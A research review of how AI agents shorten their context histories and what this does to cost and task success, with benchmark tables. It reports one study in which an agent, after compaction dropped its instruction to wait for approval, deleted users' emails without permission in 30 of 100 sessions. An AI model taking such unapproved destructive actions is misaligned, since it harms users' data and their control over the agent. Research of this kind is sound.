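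In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) measured costs from real Claude Code bills rather than simulated prices. Across 103 tasks, their most aggressive method removed 38.4 percent of the tokens in tool outputs, yet cost rose by 6.8 percent. The tasks were short, averaging about 4.5 model responses, and tool outputs accounted for only 3.3 percent of the cost. Removing 38 percent of those outputs could therefore save little more than 1 percent of the bill, and a small increase in the number of turns outweighed that saving. A long session full of test logs could save far more.

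### When to edit the history

Changing the prompt less often is the simplest way to save more. *Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of shortening the history across nearly 35,000 agent runs. For one Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, clearing old tool outputs only when the context passed a set length cut the estimated bill by 29% compared with keeping the full history. Clearing them after every step cut it by only 5%, although the agent used a similar number of tokens. *CADOC* (2026) describes software that decides when to make changes. It collects possible replacements and makes them together once the cost of waiting justifies rebuilding the cache.

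Compaction can pay for itself sooner than masking, because a summary replaces nearly all of the history and leaves little text after the edit. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 replaces a 150,000-token history with a 3,000-token summary. If the summary call reads the history from the cache, reading costs $0.03, generating the summary costs $0.12 and storing it costs $0.03. Each later step saves about $0.03, so the edit pays for itself in roughly six steps. If the summary call starts with different instructions and misses the cache, reading the history costs $1.20, and the edit takes about 46 steps to pay for itself. Neither estimate includes the cost of fetching lost details again.

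The savings from compaction vary accordingly. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports lower costs across models, agent programs and benchmarks, in a calculation that assumes perfect caching. With small models and short windows, *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) found no saving per session but a 13 percent lower cost per solved task, because the agent kept working on tasks it would otherwise have abandoned when the window filled up.

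A good time to shorten the history is after a pause long enough for the cache to expire, because the provider has to process the whole history again anyway. Masking 60,000 tokens of old output before resuming a 119,000-token session on Fable 5.2 would cut the cost of reloading the history from $1.19 to about $0.59, and later steps would be cheaper too. Without such a pause, the end of a task is also a good time, since the agent is less likely to need the old files again.

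Keeping text out of the history avoids breaking the cache. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, found that agents on benchmark tasks later referred to only 27 percent of the tokens in their tool outputs. Their system cut costs by up to 35 percent by removing unneeded output before it enters the history and combining independent tool calls, among other measures. The Huawei team's loss from simple truncation suggests that the choice of what to remove matters more than the amount.

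Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found in *CORVUS* that 26 percent of file reads by Claude Sonnet 4 were repeats. Their software keeps a single, current copy of each file at the end of the prompt, after the history. It cut input tokens by 9 to 50 percent and token costs by up to 51 percent. But the history grows in front of the files, so they can't be read from the cache, and the provider charges full price for them at every step. At c = 0.025, 10,000 tokens of these files cost as much per step as 400,000 cached tokens. Much of the saving probably comes from the shorter runs, which had up to 37 percent fewer steps.

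Operators who run their own models have more options. With *Contexture* (2026), the agent keeps sending its full history, and the serving software removes the chosen parts from every request, so later prompts still match the shortened version in the cache. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) deletes entries from the KV cache without changing the prompt text. This can avoid processing the later tokens again, which removes the (1 − c) × S term from the rule. However, the remaining keys and values were computed when the deleted text was still there, so the model's output can differ from what it would be if the prompt had never included that text.

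## What short histories do to task success

Shortening an agent's history may make it cheaper to run, but the saving is worthless if the agent stops finishing its tasks. Whether it still finishes them depends mostly on what the software removes and whether the agent can get it back, and compaction removes the most.

### How compaction works

The software that Belcak and colleagues used follows a common procedure. With a total limit of 24,000 tokens, it works like this:

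1. The agent works normally until its history passes a threshold of 18,000 tokens. The remaining 6,000 leave room for the summary.
2. The software adds an instruction to the end of the conversation asking the model to write a summary of limited length.
3. The software starts a new conversation containing the same system prompt, the original task and the summary.
4. The agent continues with its next action. When the history reaches the threshold again, the model summarizes the new steps together with the old summary.

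Some software also carries over recent text unchanged. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested a version that keeps the initial instructions and the ten most recent events. Codex keeps the most recent user messages.

Belcak and colleagues say that ordinary summaries work poorly for this purpose because they give all facts equal weight and overemphasize whatever the history repeats. Summaries written as briefs for the remaining work gave the best results. These contained a near-verbatim copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, its plan, the conditions for finishing, and pointers to useful files. The prompt in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) has separate headings for decisions, open tasks, constraints, unanswered requests and exact identifiers such as file paths and port numbers.

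Zhu and colleagues counted 1,519 compactions in the developers' logs. They looked for drops of at least 64,000 tokens in one step, from close to the session's peak, that the context didn't quickly regain, so they missed compactions of shorter histories. Only 9.7 percent of sessions had a compaction, but those sessions averaged 3.7 each, and one in a hundred of them had 33 or more. Compactions occurred in 18.4 percent of Codex sessions and 4.5 percent of sessions in Claude Code, which allows longer contexts. About 86 percent of compactions came after a tool result instead of a user message, so the model usually had to write the summary in the middle of a task.

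### Keeping text out of the context

With selective reading, the agent searches a stored file and opens only the relevant passages. Belcak and colleagues gave the agent a reading command that returns at most 8,000 characters at a time. In one test question, the agent had to translate a sentence from Kalamang, a language of Indonesia, using a grammar of about a million characters. It searched for a word from the sentence, read the 36 lines around a match, and then looked up more of the grammar and its examples. Only these excerpts entered its context.

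A subagent is a second agent that the main agent starts with an empty context and a specific assignment. Suppose that finding a faulty function requires reading 40,000 tokens of code, and the subagent reports the result in 500. Over the next 50 steps, the main agent avoids about 2 million tokens of cache reads, which would cost $0.40 on Claude Fable 5.2. A subagent is given its question before it reads, while a model writing a summary must predict what later steps will need. But the main agent misses any other important information in those files unless the subagent reports it.

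Single-action compaction is the most extreme method. The agent receives the task and a written description of the current state, takes one action, reads the result and rewrites the description. The software then discards the conversation and starts a new one.

### The Nvidia compaction experiments

Belcak and colleagues compared these methods with full histories on 13 benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Six of the benchmarks had long-horizon tasks, and on these they tried limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with a limit of 16,000 tokens, which they used on all six.

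| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, full history | Opus 4.5, compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol, full history | GPT-5.6 Sol, compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 | 68.8 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 77.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 47.2 | 48.3 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| FRAMES | 81.0 | 79.6 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 62.0 | 61.5 | 39.5 | 39.0 |
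| τ²-bench (customer service) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 73.9 | 74.5 |

Across all limits, compaction changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points for Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, especially on Terminal-Bench, where a single task accounts for 1.1 points.

The result is good evidence that strong models can work from summaries, but most of these tasks had short histories. On SWE-bench Verified, the median full-history run peaked at 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the median task needed no compaction under a 48,000-token limit. Histories in the developers' logs were typically several times longer.

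Weaker models' scores fell more. All five open-weight models tested scored 3.6 to 49.4 points lower on SWE-bench Verified with the 16,000-token limit. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0 to 3.6 percent, mostly because its long outputs left little room for progress between compactions. At 32,000 tokens, three of the five stayed within a point of their full-history scores.

Single-action compaction did surprisingly well, given a median peak context of only 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 51.8 percent of Terminal-Bench with it, slightly more than with full histories. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.0 and 3.3 points lower than with full histories. Both models did better with ordinary compaction at its best setting than with single-action compaction.

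On the seven long-input benchmarks, the agent read selectively and compacted only when necessary. The comparison runs put the whole input into the prompt. The table gives scores in percent. The limit was 16,000 tokens, except on the needle test, where it was 48,000.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, whole input | Opus 4.5, selective reading | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole input | GPT-5.6 Sol, selective reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
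| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (sets of reports, cases or papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| Counting-Stars (exact matches) | 65.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 | 81.2 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Some of the largest gains probably come from inputs that the comparison runs didn't receive in full. BABILong's 550 questions have inputs of five lengths, from 64,000 to a million tokens. If each length had the same number of questions, the inputs would average at least 250,000 tokens, but the whole-input runs used only about 130,000 per question. Opus 4.5's window holds 200,000 tokens, so the longest inputs couldn't fit.

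LOONG and AA-LCR are fairer tests because most of their inputs fit in the context window, but output length also differed between the two methods. On LOONG, Opus 4.5 wrote about 200 tokens per question when given the whole input and about 4,200 when it read selectively, so some of its gain could come from working longer on each question. The results still show that selective reading is a practical substitute for putting everything in the prompt, at least for questions that suggest what to search for.

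### Why the estimated savings are so large

Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction cut the cost of the long-horizon tasks by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8 for Opus 4.5 and by a factor of 2.4 to 5.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Huawei experiments, Yang and colleagues found that summarization raised costs for two of three models when cache reads cost a tenth as much as fresh input.

The two studies price tokens differently. Yang and colleagues charged a fixed price per token, with a discount for cache reads, as providers do. Belcak and colleagues estimated what tokens would cost if prices followed the cost of serving each window size. Based on their throughput tests, they assumed that a token served with a 16,000-token window costs a fifth as much as one served with the full window, and applied this reduction to input and cache reads as well as output.

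Their results at list prices look much more like the Huawei results. The table shows the cost of all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Model | Full history | 16,000-token limit, list prices | 16,000-token limit, estimated serving-based prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $420 | $313 | $63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168 | $203 | $41 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, compaction cut spending on cache reads from $40 to $18 but raised spending on output from $62 to $106. At list prices, compaction cost more than keeping full histories in 21 of the 22 combinations of benchmark and limit. For Opus 4.5, it cost more in only 7 of the 22, because that model used far more cached tokens to begin with.

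The serving-based estimate probably overstates the savings on these tasks. It prices full-history runs as if the provider served every token at a window of 200,000 or 272,000 tokens, but most of the conversations were far shorter. A provider's costs depend mainly on how many tokens the contexts hold.

### Whether any task needs a long context

Belcak and colleagues describe a task on which compaction is certain to fail. An agent has a tool that tosses a coin and reports the result. A summary with a fixed maximum length eventually can't hold every result, so the agent will be unable to answer some questions about past tosses, such as how the 4,000th landed. They reply that the software can save every message in a file and let the agent search it. The agent then needs access to its history, but it doesn't need the whole history in its context.

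This works for the coin tosses, and a program could also use the file to count the heads. It works less well when nothing prompts the agent to search. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, just as they can produce the same fixed-size state. A saved record preserves the difference, but the agent has to look for it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) argues that an agent has little reason to search if it doesn't know what the software removed, so the new context should indicate what was removed.

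Tasks in which many details matter together are harder to do with a short history. Suppose an agent has 100 notes of 1,000 tokens each and must find two that contradict each other, without knowing what they disagree about. One prompt of 100,000 tokens can hold them all. An agent that can read only ten notes at a time could divide them into 20 groups of five and read every pair of groups, which takes 190 prompts and 1.9 million tokens. It could save tokens by first listing the claims in each note, but the contradiction might depend on a detail that it left off the list. Belcak and colleagues correctly note that anything computable can be computed by reading a limited amount at a time, but this doesn't determine how many tokens the work takes or how often the model gets it right.

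Two benchmarks suggest that short contexts reduce accuracy when evidence is scattered. FRAMES questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and both models lost 1.3 to 3.7 points of accuracy on them at every context limit that Belcak and colleagues tried. Devoto and colleagues used OfficeQA Pro v2, which has 90 questions about US government finances that agents answer by searching a large document collection. With automatic compaction, Kimi K3 scored 41 percent at a limit of 32,000 tokens and 52 percent at 64,000. That difference of about ten questions is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the FRAMES result.

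*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests tasks that an agent had completed without compaction. After compaction, the four strongest models all failed on 15.2 percent of the search tasks, 7.3 percent of the coding tasks and 32.0 percent of the workspace tasks. Within each group, the length of the history didn't explain which tasks were hard. The paper's case studies suggest that difficulty depended instead on how many essential details the history contained. Agents did better when their progress was stored outside the conversation. This may be why coding suffered least, since edited files survive compaction.

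Strong models can do many current benchmark tasks with short contexts, especially when they can search the original material, but they do some tasks less reliably or have to read much more to complete them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the title *You don't need long context*.

### What summaries leave out

Summaries often lose instructions about how to do a task even when they preserve the task itself. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete and to wait for the user's approval before acting. The software compacted the history at 100,000 tokens, and the user then sent a message such as "continue".

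The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction lowered the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

In a larger test with 15 such constraints, the summaries and other shortened histories kept only 17 percent on average. Several factors changed the rate:

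- **Length.** The best methods kept about 90 percent of constraints in histories of 10,000 tokens from one dataset, but far fewer at 100,000.
- **Position.** Constraints near the end usually survived more often, probably because the instruction to summarize comes right after them.
- **Wording.** Introducing a constraint as important raised one model's rate from 24 to 38 percent.

Wang and colleagues also had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which the software added after the summary. The list preserved more than 90 percent of the constraints, and the share of test questions on which the main model followed the constraint rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. Keeping the list takes little compute, because users write only a small part of an agent's history.

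Busch and colleagues found almost no such losses with stronger models. They planted facts and standing rules in sessions of 35 to 212 turns and asked about the facts later. Hundreds of these questions came after a compaction. Claude Code, Codex and two other agents, running Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, kept every fact except one.

Newer models are one likely reason for the difference. Another is that Wang and colleagues built some of their histories by joining more than a hundred separate chats, which makes one early instruction easy to overlook. The rules also differed, since Busch and colleagues used requirements, such as ending every reply with a certain line, instead of prohibitions, such as "don't delete anything". In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 percent at turn 5 to 33 percent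 at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100 percent. Busch and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence of whether models keep following prohibitions.

A summary can also keep a fact but change how certain it seems. In one *CompAct-Bench* case, all twelve summaries included the central fact, but how certain they made it seem differed between the runs that finished quickly and those that ran out of budget. If a summary presents a guess as a finding, the agent may never check it.

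### When masking stops helping search agents

Observation masking keeps the model's own reasoning and tool requests, so it removes less than compaction does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tested masking on agents that search for answers to difficult questions. They masked all but the latest five sets of tool results, and the agent could reopen any page it had already found.

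| Model | Test | Accuracy, full history | Accuracy, masking | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | BrowseComp-Plus, weak search tool | 28.9 | 35.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | BrowseComp-Plus, strong search tool | 62.9 | 74.6 | 53.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | BrowseComp-Plus, strong search tool | 79.4 | 79.5 | 68.7 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus, strong search tool | 80.7 | 79.6 | 48.3 |
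| GPT-OSS-120B | GAIA, live web | 72.8 | 68.0 | 0.0 |

Masking helped most when the search tool found the right pages but the model struggled to pick out the answer. A weak search tool found less useful evidence for masking to uncover. The strongest models could already ignore irrelevant pages, so masking helped them little and sometimes removed evidence they needed. Masking corrected about three wrong answers for each right one it spoiled with Qwen3.5-35B, but only about one with GPT-OSS-120B.

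Attention measurements help explain why masking usually does little harm. Tool results made up more than 85 percent of the tokens in the Qwen agents' histories, but in the three models measured they received only 26 percent of the attention at the start of each reasoning step, compared with 54 percent for the models' own earlier reasoning. Tool results from before the latest turn received much less attention than those from the latest turn. But a page that receives little attention can still contain the answer, and when masking led to a wrong answer, the agent used many more tokens because it had to search again.

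The study didn't include the strongest commercial models. If the pattern holds for them, masking would help accuracy less as models improve, and the main reason to use it would be lower cost.

### Agents that choose when to compact

A fixed threshold for summarizing takes no account of what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had confirmed four facts that together identified a mushroom. A badly timed summary erased them, and the agent guessed wrong. In another test, a small Qwen model worked on competition mathematics problems with summaries at regular intervals. Its answers changed between right and wrong after a summary 2,495 times, and 40.4 percent of those changes were from right to wrong.

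Their remedy is a short checklist that the model consults at intervals. According to the checklist, the model should compact after finishing part of the task, and wait if it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation. On a search benchmark, this raised accuracy by 5.3 to 9.2 points over keeping the full history. Without the checklist, some of the open-weight models compacted at bad moments and others hardly compacted at all.

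Busch and colleagues gave seven newer models a compaction tool, a tool for replacing individual results with notes, and one paragraph of advice. Each model worked through three long programming sessions with the tools and three without. The table shows the average cost per session and how many of the 80 solvable scientific programming steps each model completed.

| Model | Cache-read price c | Cost with tools | Cost without | Steps with tools | Steps without |
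|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | $4.80 | $8.37 | 77 | 80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.05 | $5.03 | $7.30 | 71 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.1 | $31.61 | $60.39 | 71 | 76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.025 | $19.46 | $19.14 | 70 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.05 | $4.50 | $5.37 | 65 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.1 | $2.71 | $2.72 | 50 | 49 |
| Muse Wonder | 0.05 | $17.16 | $14.35 | 53 | 56 |

Opus 5.5 usually compacted between tasks, three or four times per session, and kept its context below 80,000 tokens. It cost 34 percent less than Claude Code with a 200,000-token window and succeeded about as often. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote much longer summaries and cost 16 percent more than Codex. Fable 5.1 saved no money because its cache reads were already cheap. Three sessions per model are too few to establish small differences in success, but five of the seven models completed fewer steps with the tools.

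Devoto and colleagues found that letting a model choose when to compact its history helped less as the context limit rose. On OfficeQA Pro v2 with a 32,000-token limit, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56 percent when it chose when to compact and 21 percent when the software chose. GPT-6.1 Sol also retrieved archived text after 19 percent of its compactions.

Instructions about when to compact also matter. Devoto and colleagues normally told models to consider compacting only when the context was 85 percent full. Without that advice, Kimi K3's median first compaction at a limit of 128,000 tokens came when the context was only 29 percent full. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower without it than with automatic compaction.
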